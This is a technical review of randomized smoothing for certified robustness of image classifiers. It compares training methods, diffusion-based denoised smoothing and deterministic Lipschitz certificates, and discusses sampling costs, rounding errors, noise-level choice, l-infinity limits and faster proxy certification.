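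The next table compares the three training methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5. The last three columns give certified accuracy. For adversarial training, Zhai and colleagues used the released network with the largest average certified radius.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| Attacks on g | 54% | 49% | 43% | 37% |
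| MACER | 64% | 53% | 43% | 31% |

MACER works better at small radii, while training on attacks against g works better at large ones. Clean accuracy differs more on CIFAR-10, where the network trained on attacks classified 50% of clean images correctly at this noise level, compared with 65% for noise training and 66% for MACER.

MACER and training on attacks on g both take more computation than training with noise alone. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, training took 1.3 hours with noise alone, 62 hours with MACER and 83 hours with attacks on g. Zhai and colleagues trained MACER for nearly three times as many passes through the data as the other two methods. With the same number of passes, MACER did about as well as training on attacks in a quarter of the time.

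### Removing the noise before classification

Training a new classifier for every noise level is inconvenient, and impossible for someone who can only send images to a company's classifier over the internet. The theorem offers a way around this, because f can be any function. It can be a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, followed by an existing classifier:

f(x + ε) = classifier(denoiser(x + ε)).

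The certificate then covers the majority vote of this whole pipeline, while the existing classifier keeps its weights.

Earlier defences also cleaned up images before classifying them, but they tried to remove the adversarial perturbation, and better attacks broke many of these defences. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds. An attacker can still try to make the denoiser fail, but no perturbation within the certified radius can change the vote.

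Salman and colleagues trained denoisers in two ways. The first minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. The second trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives both images the same label, which matters more for the vote than exact pixel values. If the classifier's weights are secret, the second method can use a different classifier during training.

Putting a denoiser in front of the ordinary ResNet-50 raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when Salman and colleagues treated the network's weights as secret. A ResNet-50 trained with noise reached 52%. At radius 1, certified accuracy was at most 14% with the denoiser and 39% with noise training. The researchers also applied the method to commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to their weights.

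### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models, which were developed to generate images, soon provided much better denoisers. They learn to remove Gaussian noise at many noise levels. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier without training either further.

The only adjustment is to match the two conventions for adding noise. Smoothing uses x + ε, while a diffusion model expects an image of the form

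√α x + √(1 − α) z,

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α depends on the noise level. Multiplying x + ε by √α gives noise with standard deviation √α σ, so the two forms agree if ασ² = 1 − α, or α = 1/(1 + σ²). The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles σ. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, and α is ½.

The ImageNet classifier was BEiT-large, which has 305 million parameters and labels 88.6% of clean images correctly on its own. The diffusion model has 552 million. Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 random test images with 10,000 noisy copies each:

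| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros arise because a sample of 10,000 votes cannot certify a radius much above three times σ, even if it is unanimous.

The best earlier result at radius 0.5 was 57%. The improvement came from a larger classifier trained on more data and from a better denoiser. Experiments on CIFAR-10 partly separate these causes. With a classifier and a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, compared with 41% for the earlier denoisers with a different classifier. Using a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger dataset raised certified accuracy to 63.0%.

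Part of the denoiser's advantage comes from training at many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range that diffusion models normally use. At σ = 0.5, the same classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by the first denoiser and 72.3% of those cleaned by the second.

Diffusion models usually generate an image in many small steps, but here a single step worked better. Each additional step of the standard process adds new noise, and the model fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. A single step gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original. A multi-step procedure that adds no new noise worked even better, but it required 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

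Invented details are also the likely reason for the method's weakness at high noise levels. At radius 3 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy of 13.1% is about ten points below the 23.4% that an earlier method had reached with specially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 results follow a similar pattern. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
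| Noise training | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| MACER | 71% | 59% | 46% | 38% |
| Attacks on g | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Attacks on g, with extra images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 49.5% | 36.4% |

Fine-tuning here means briefly training the classifier on denoised images, so that it gets used to the denoiser's mistakes.

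Much of the later work refines this step. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, uses the classifier's confidence to detect images in which the denoiser has produced a different object, and leaves them out of the fine-tuning. The resulting classifiers beat earlier denoised-smoothing methods at every radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the denoiser's errors to a wrong estimate of the added noise. Its method trains the classifier against adversarially chosen errors of this kind, and the paper reports higher certified accuracy than all earlier l2 methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

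Other recent work changes the denoising or the smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to multi-step denoising and finds that a vote among five denoised versions of each noisy copy raises certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the requirement that all inputs share one noise level but still builds its base classifiers from diffusion denoisers.

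### Comparison with deterministic guarantees

Hu and colleagues trained a version of LipNeXt, the largest network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, for radius 1, which allows a direct comparison at that radius on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | deterministic |
| ResNet-50, noise training | 57% | 37% | probabilistic |
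| ResNet-50, MACER | 64% | 43% | probabilistic |
| BEiT-large with diffusion denoiser | 77.1% | 54.3% | probabilistic |

Unlike a deterministic guarantee, which is certain if the bound and the arithmetic are correct, a smoothing certificate can be wrong if the sampled votes happen to be unrepresentative. At the usual setting, the chance of this is at most 0.1% per image, so such errors would add only about 0.1 points to certified accuracy on average. Neither these errors nor the small test samples can explain a gap of 32 points.

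The comparison is not entirely even, because BEiT-large learned from images outside the standard ImageNet training set and LipNeXt did not. But the ResNet-50 networks had no extra data either, and they are far smaller than LipNeXt. LipNeXt's main practical advantage is that it certifies an image in one run, whereas smoothing needs thousands.

On CIFAR-10 the gap is smaller. With generated training images, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at radius 72/255 (0.28) and 55.8% at radius 108/255 (0.42). At the larger radius of 0.5, the fine-tuned diffusion pipeline reaches 65.5% and Chen and colleagues' smoothed diffusion classifier reaches 70.7%.

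Smoothing can compete with IBP-based training in the l-infinity norm when the perturbations are small. A change of up to 2/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of at most 0.435, so a certificate for that radius covers it. This gives the best network of Salman and colleagues a certified accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 65.08% for the best ReLU network of Melis and colleagues, from 2026. However, Salman and colleagues chose their network from a set that included networks trained with extra images.

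Certifying against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certify about 25% of images at that radius using smoothing, while IBP certifies about 35%. Smoothing therefore does not outperform the direct methods for every kind of perturbation.

### Whether robustness becomes supervised learning

Cohen and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces robust classification to "the comparably solved domain of supervised learning". The form of the certificate supports the claim that smoothing achieves this reduction, since the certificate depends on f only through the labels f gives to noisy images. Progress since 2019 also supports it. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 rose from 37% to 54.3% without a new theorem, mainly because researchers had built better classifiers and denoisers for other purposes.

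But the usual goal of supervised learning, high average accuracy, is not quite the right one here. Consider two base classifiers that are both right on 80% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5:

| Correct votes | Certified accuracy at 0.4 | Certified accuracy at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every image | 100% | 0% |
| 99% on four fifths of the images, 4% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

The average accuracy is the same, but the certificates are very different because they depend on how the correct votes are distributed over the images. The best distribution depends on the radius one wants to certify. This is why MACER and training on attacks can improve on noise training with the same architecture.

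Calling the classification of noisy images "comparably solved" is too optimistic at high noise levels. BEiT-large classifies 88.6% of clean images correctly, but only 60.0% after smoothing and denoising at σ = 1, and only 13.1% of images have a correct label with a certified radius of 3. Smoothing replaces a proof about a deep network's internals with a learning problem that researchers know how to work on, but noise makes that problem much harder than ordinary image classification.

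## What the smoothed guarantee costs and where it stops

The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on p_A, the share of all possible noisy copies that the base network f assigns to the winning class A. This share has a formula for a linear classifier, but no practical method computes it exactly for a deep network, because that would require measuring an irregular region in thousands of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate p_A from a random sample of noisy copies, which takes time and leaves a small chance of error.

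### The certification algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess at A.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound that is at or below the true share with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius that the formula gives for the bound. Otherwise abstain.

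A wrong guess in the first step does little harm because the algorithm almost always abstains. The true share of a wrong class is at most one half, so its lower bound rarely exceeds one half.

The second step needs new copies because a class may win a sample partly by luck. Suppose two classes each have a true share of one half. The lower bound for either class then exceeds one half about 0.1% of the time. Choosing the class after seeing the count would double the chance of an error to about 0.2%.

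The lower bound is a standard one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the class gets k of n votes, the bound is the true share at which k or more votes would occur with probability α, the permitted failure probability, which is 0.001 here. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 2.29σ. A true share of 0.99 would give 2.33σ, so sampling reduces the radius only slightly. With 990 of 1,000 votes, the radius falls to about 2.0σ.

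If all n votes agree, the bound is the share p for which pⁿ = α, or p = α^(1/n). This limits the radius that any image can get:

| Noisy copies | Bound after a unanimous vote | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The limit applies even if f returns A everywhere, in which case the smoothed classifier g has an infinite robust radius. In the last rows of the table, using ten times as many copies adds only about half a σ to the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ requires roughly 100,000 copies, but the formula gives about 218,000.

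### Certifying and predicting

In the 2019 experiments, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days. LiResNet, which has a built-in Lipschitz bound, certifies all of them in less than a minute.

A user who needs only the label can use far fewer copies. The prediction algorithm compares the votes for the top two classes and abstains if an even split could plausibly have produced the difference. At a failure probability of 0.001, a vote of 67 to 33 is enough for an answer, but 66 to 34 is not. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet at σ = 0.25:

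| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. Most of the abstentions were on images that g misclassifies anyway, so the small sample loses little accuracy.

An attacker can also try to make the prediction algorithm abstain. Near the edge of the certified radius, the true answer of g is still A, but A may have only slightly more than half of the votes. A small sample often can't confirm such a narrow majority, so the algorithm will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. For example, if p_A is 0.99 at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16. The proof of the theorem also shows that A keeps at least 80% of the votes within a radius of 0.74, and 100 copies are nearly always enough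 to detect a lead of that size.

### Whether a probabilistic guarantee is good enough

Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, object that smoothing can certify an image falsely. They consider even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% unacceptable in security-critical applications, where a guarantee must be absolute. They add that lowering the rate would require many more noisy copies of each image.

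The number of copies grows slowly, however. After a unanimous vote, certifying a radius for which the required share is p takes

n = ln(1/α) / ln(1/p)

copies. For a radius of 3σ, the numbers are:

| Failure probability | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 5,100 |
| 1 in a million | 10,200 |
| 1 in a billion | 15,300 |
| 1 in a trillion | 20,500 |

Making a failure a million times less likely thus takes only three times as many copies. Keeping the 100,000 copies and lowering the failure probability to one in a billion instead reduces the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little when they varied the failure probability α.

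The usual α of 0.001 is still too high for some uses. A system that certifies a million images at this setting could issue up to about a thousand false certificates. An attacker could also resubmit the same image until an unlucky sample certifies it. To keep the total risk over a million queries below 0.001, α would have to be one in a billion, which the table shows is practical.

The noise must also be unpredictable. If a system reuses the same noise vectors and an attacker knows them, the attacker can search for a perturbation that fools the noisy copies of the input they produce. Zargarbashi and colleagues state as a condition of their own method that the system draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation.

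Smoothing cannot satisfy a rule that requires certainty, however many samples it uses. But a one-in-a-billion chance of sampling error is probably a smaller risk than software faults, which affect deterministic certificates too. The other part of Hu and colleagues' objection, the number of network runs per image, is harder to answer. They point out that these runs have limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

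### Rounding errors

The radius theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, but computers store numbers with limited precision, which can produce a false certificate. As an artificial example, suppose a program's noise values are always multiples of 0.001, and f returns A if its single input is a multiple of 0.001 and B otherwise. At x = 0, every noisy copy is a multiple of 0.001, so A wins unanimously and gets the largest possible radius. At x = 0.0005, no noisy copy is a multiple of 0.001, so B wins unanimously.

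With exact Gaussian noise, f would almost never receive a multiple of 0.001, and g would return B at both points. The rounding leaves information about the original input in the last digits of each noisy copy, which f can use. An ordinary image classifier is unlikely to do this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every f.

One repair is to make the rounding part of the base classifier. Let the new classifier first round each pixel value to a whole brightness step and then apply f. The theorem covers this classifier like any other. The program now has to draw rounded Gaussian noise with the correct probabilities. The chance that the noise rounds to k steps is

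Φ((k + ½)/s) − Φ((k − ½)/s),

where s is the noise level in steps, or 127.5 for σ = 0.5. A program can calculate these chances to any precision and choose among them with random bits. The pixel values of an 8-bit image are whole steps too, so the addition is exact. Since the noise is typically more than a hundred steps, rounding it to a whole step hardly changes the image. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein described the problem and a repair for it in 2022.

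Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the smoothed guarantee, because f is defined as whatever the program computes. It can invalidate Lipschitz and interval certificates, whose proofs depend on the calculations in every layer.

### Choosing the noise level

The noise level σ sets both the largest possible radius and the difficulty of the images that f has to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, where radius 0 means clean accuracy:

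| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.81σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. No row is best at every radius, so the user must decide in advance which radius matters most.

The best noise level σ also differs from image to image, but the proof fails if σ can change freely with the input. The proof compares two noise clouds of the same width whose centres are a short distance apart. In high dimensions, clouds of different widths can be almost completely separate even if their centres nearly coincide.

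The formula for the radius can fail if σ varies between inputs. For example, if σ is 0.5 at a 224 by 224 colour image x but 0.505 at a point very close to it, the typical length of the noise vector is 194.0 at x and 195.9 at the neighbouring point. In both cases the length varies by only about 0.35. If f returns A within a distance of 195 from x and B beyond it, A gets about 99.8% of the votes at x but 0.5% at the neighbouring point. The formula gives a radius of about 1.4 at x, yet a tiny step that changes σ by 1% reverses the answer. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only very slightly.

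*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, allows σ to vary between images but requires it to be constant near each one. If σ is constant within distance R_σ of x, then g is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier there. The prediction at x is therefore robust within the smaller of R_σ and the usual certified radius.

To prove that σ is constant, the method uses smoothing a second time. A network picks the classifier's noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a majority vote over noisy copies of the input makes this choice robust. The two certificates split the permitted failure probability equally. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds on average, compared with 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

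The ImageNet results show the effect of this flexibility. All the classifiers use diffusion denoisers, and the researchers fine-tuned the one in the last row for its varying noise levels.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

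At every radius in the table, one of the fixed noise levels does better than the varying one. With the dual method, though, a single classifier gives reasonable results over the whole range. A fixed σ is still the better choice when only one particular radius matters.

### Limits in other norms

Gaussian smoothing gives an l2 guarantee. Changing each of d values by t gives a perturbation of l2 length t√d, so the guaranteed l-infinity radius is smaller than the l2 radius by a factor of √d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this factor is about 388, and an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.66/255.

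Certifying robustness to the common l∞ benchmark perturbation of 8/255 at this resolution would require an l2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Another kind of noise might be expected to suit the l-infinity norm better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that a large class of alternatives has the same problem. They assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across the input values, and symmetric around zero with standard deviation σ. For two classes, no such noise can guarantee an l-infinity radius above

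σ / √(2d(1 − p_A))

from the vote shares alone, while Gaussian noise guarantees σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. Both contain the factor 1/√d. If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, the limit for a 224 by 224 colour image is 2.3/255, and Gaussian noise achieves 0.76/255.

The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the input values:

1. The sum of d independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ√d, whatever the shape of their distribution.
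2. Let f return A if the sum is below a threshold, chosen so that A gets a share p_A of the votes at x. By Chebyshev's inequality, the threshold is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)) above the sum at x.
3. An attacker who adds t to every value moves the sum by td. This reaches the threshold when t is at most σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)), and the vote is then evenly split.

Some kinds of noise give much smaller radii than Gaussian noise. Kumar and colleagues show that when the noise in each value is spread evenly between −b and b, the l-infinity radius is always below 2b/d, even after a unanimous vote. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that limit is about 0.003/255 on the same image.

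The lp norm adds up the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root. For any p above 2, the l2 radius must be divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p) to give an lp radius. This factor is about 20 for p = 4 on this image. In 2020, Greg Yang and colleagues found a limit of the same order for a wider class of noise.

The l1 norm does not cause this difficulty. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 59.4% on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 1 for Yang's method, which uses uniform noise.

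### What the impossibility results leave open

The limit of Kumar and colleagues applies to guarantees that must hold for every base classifier with the given vote shares. A trained network is unlikely to depend only on the sum of the pixel values, so its smoothed version may be robust at much larger l-infinity radii. Proving this requires information about the network beyond its vote shares.

Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, review several ways around the limit. Double sampling also measures the votes under a second noise distribution. For base classifiers that meet a further condition, it can certify an l2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss in the l-infinity norm. Methods that use the gradient of the vote share also go beyond the theorem's assumptions. Another option is to reduce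 the dimension of the input before smoothing. Kumari and colleagues note that the first two approaches add computation, while the last can reduce it.

The limit also assumes that σ is fixed. If doubling an image's height and width allows twice as much noise, as in the averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues, then σ and √d both double and the l-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution alone doesn't necessarily weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee is already weak at low resolution, which is why IBP certifies more CIFAR-10 images than smoothing does against changes of 8/255.

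### Cheaper certification

The safest way to save time is to stop sampling once the result is clear. The ordinary lower bound can't be used this way, because each repeated check is another chance for it to be wrong. A confidence sequence is a bound that holds at all sample sizes at once, so the algorithm can check it after every batch. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method of this kind by Voráček reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds. Certified accuracy hardly changed, at 45.6% for radius 0.5 compared with 45.4% for the standard algorithm. The method adds no assumptions about the network or the data.

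Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, is faster still, at 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it certified a CIFAR-10 image in 1.4 seconds instead of 691. It replaces the noisy runs of the network with an approximation:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and calculate how its last hidden layer would respond to a very small change in each pixel.
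2. Assume that the response stays linear for the full noise, which gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores. This step also allows for some uncertainty in the final layer's weights.
3. Convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and put a lower bound on this share into the usual radius formula.

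The added assumption is that the network is nearly linear across the whole noise cloud. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 28, and deep networks are generally far from linear over such distances. The lower bound in the last step covers the error from drawing a finite number of samples, but not the error from replacing the network with an approximation. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the third step when the scores vary little, but the algorithm does not account for that error or the error in the second step.

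The results suggest that the approximation fails badly. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0, while the new method gave 85.4%. If certificates for the smoothed classifier g are valid, their certified accuracy cannot exceed g's clean accuracy, which is close to 8.4% according to the sampling. Most of the new method's certificates must therefore be false for g.

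Lin and colleagues' certificates are probably false for the base network too. They report a certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5, but Gowal and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87% of images under attacks with an l2 length of at most 0.44. Lin and colleagues describe their certificates as formal guarantees, but without a bound on the approximation error, the certificates are only estimates.

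Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly accept a weaker guarantee. An image passes their proxy certificate if the network is confident enough on a single noisy copy of it. To set the confidence threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and ensure that images that fail it rarely pass the proxy. The guarantee holds on average over many future inputs, including attacked ones. An input whose label an attack has changed passes the proxy at most 5% of the time.

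This guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the future clean images come from the same distribution. It does not apply to any particular image, and the error rate may be higher than 5% for some classes. It also does not cover an attacker who can choose which images the system receives. Because the 5% is a share of all inputs, up to 9% of the approvals could be wrong if the proxy approves 56% of inputs.

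On ImageNet, the proxy had these certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 with a ResNet-50:

| Radius | Full certificate, 2,000 runs | Proxy, 51 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 runs to determine the label and only one for the certificate. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29% at radius 0.14 and lower at the larger radii.

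The proxy becomes less useful at larger radii because its threshold must also allow for an attack on the confidence score. During calibration, the permitted rate of 5% shrinks to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. With 500 calibration images, the method can't verify a rate below about 0.2%, so it approves nothing at radius 0.75. A calibration that used more computation, with up to 20,000 noisy copies per image, made this radius possible for a vision transformer.

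Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for tasks where occasional errors are acceptable, such as auditing large datasets. It can also serve as a filter, so that the full certificate is run only on the images the proxy rejects. This raised the share of approved images slightly above the full certificate's, but the average number of runs was still 829, and the 5% error allowance still applied.
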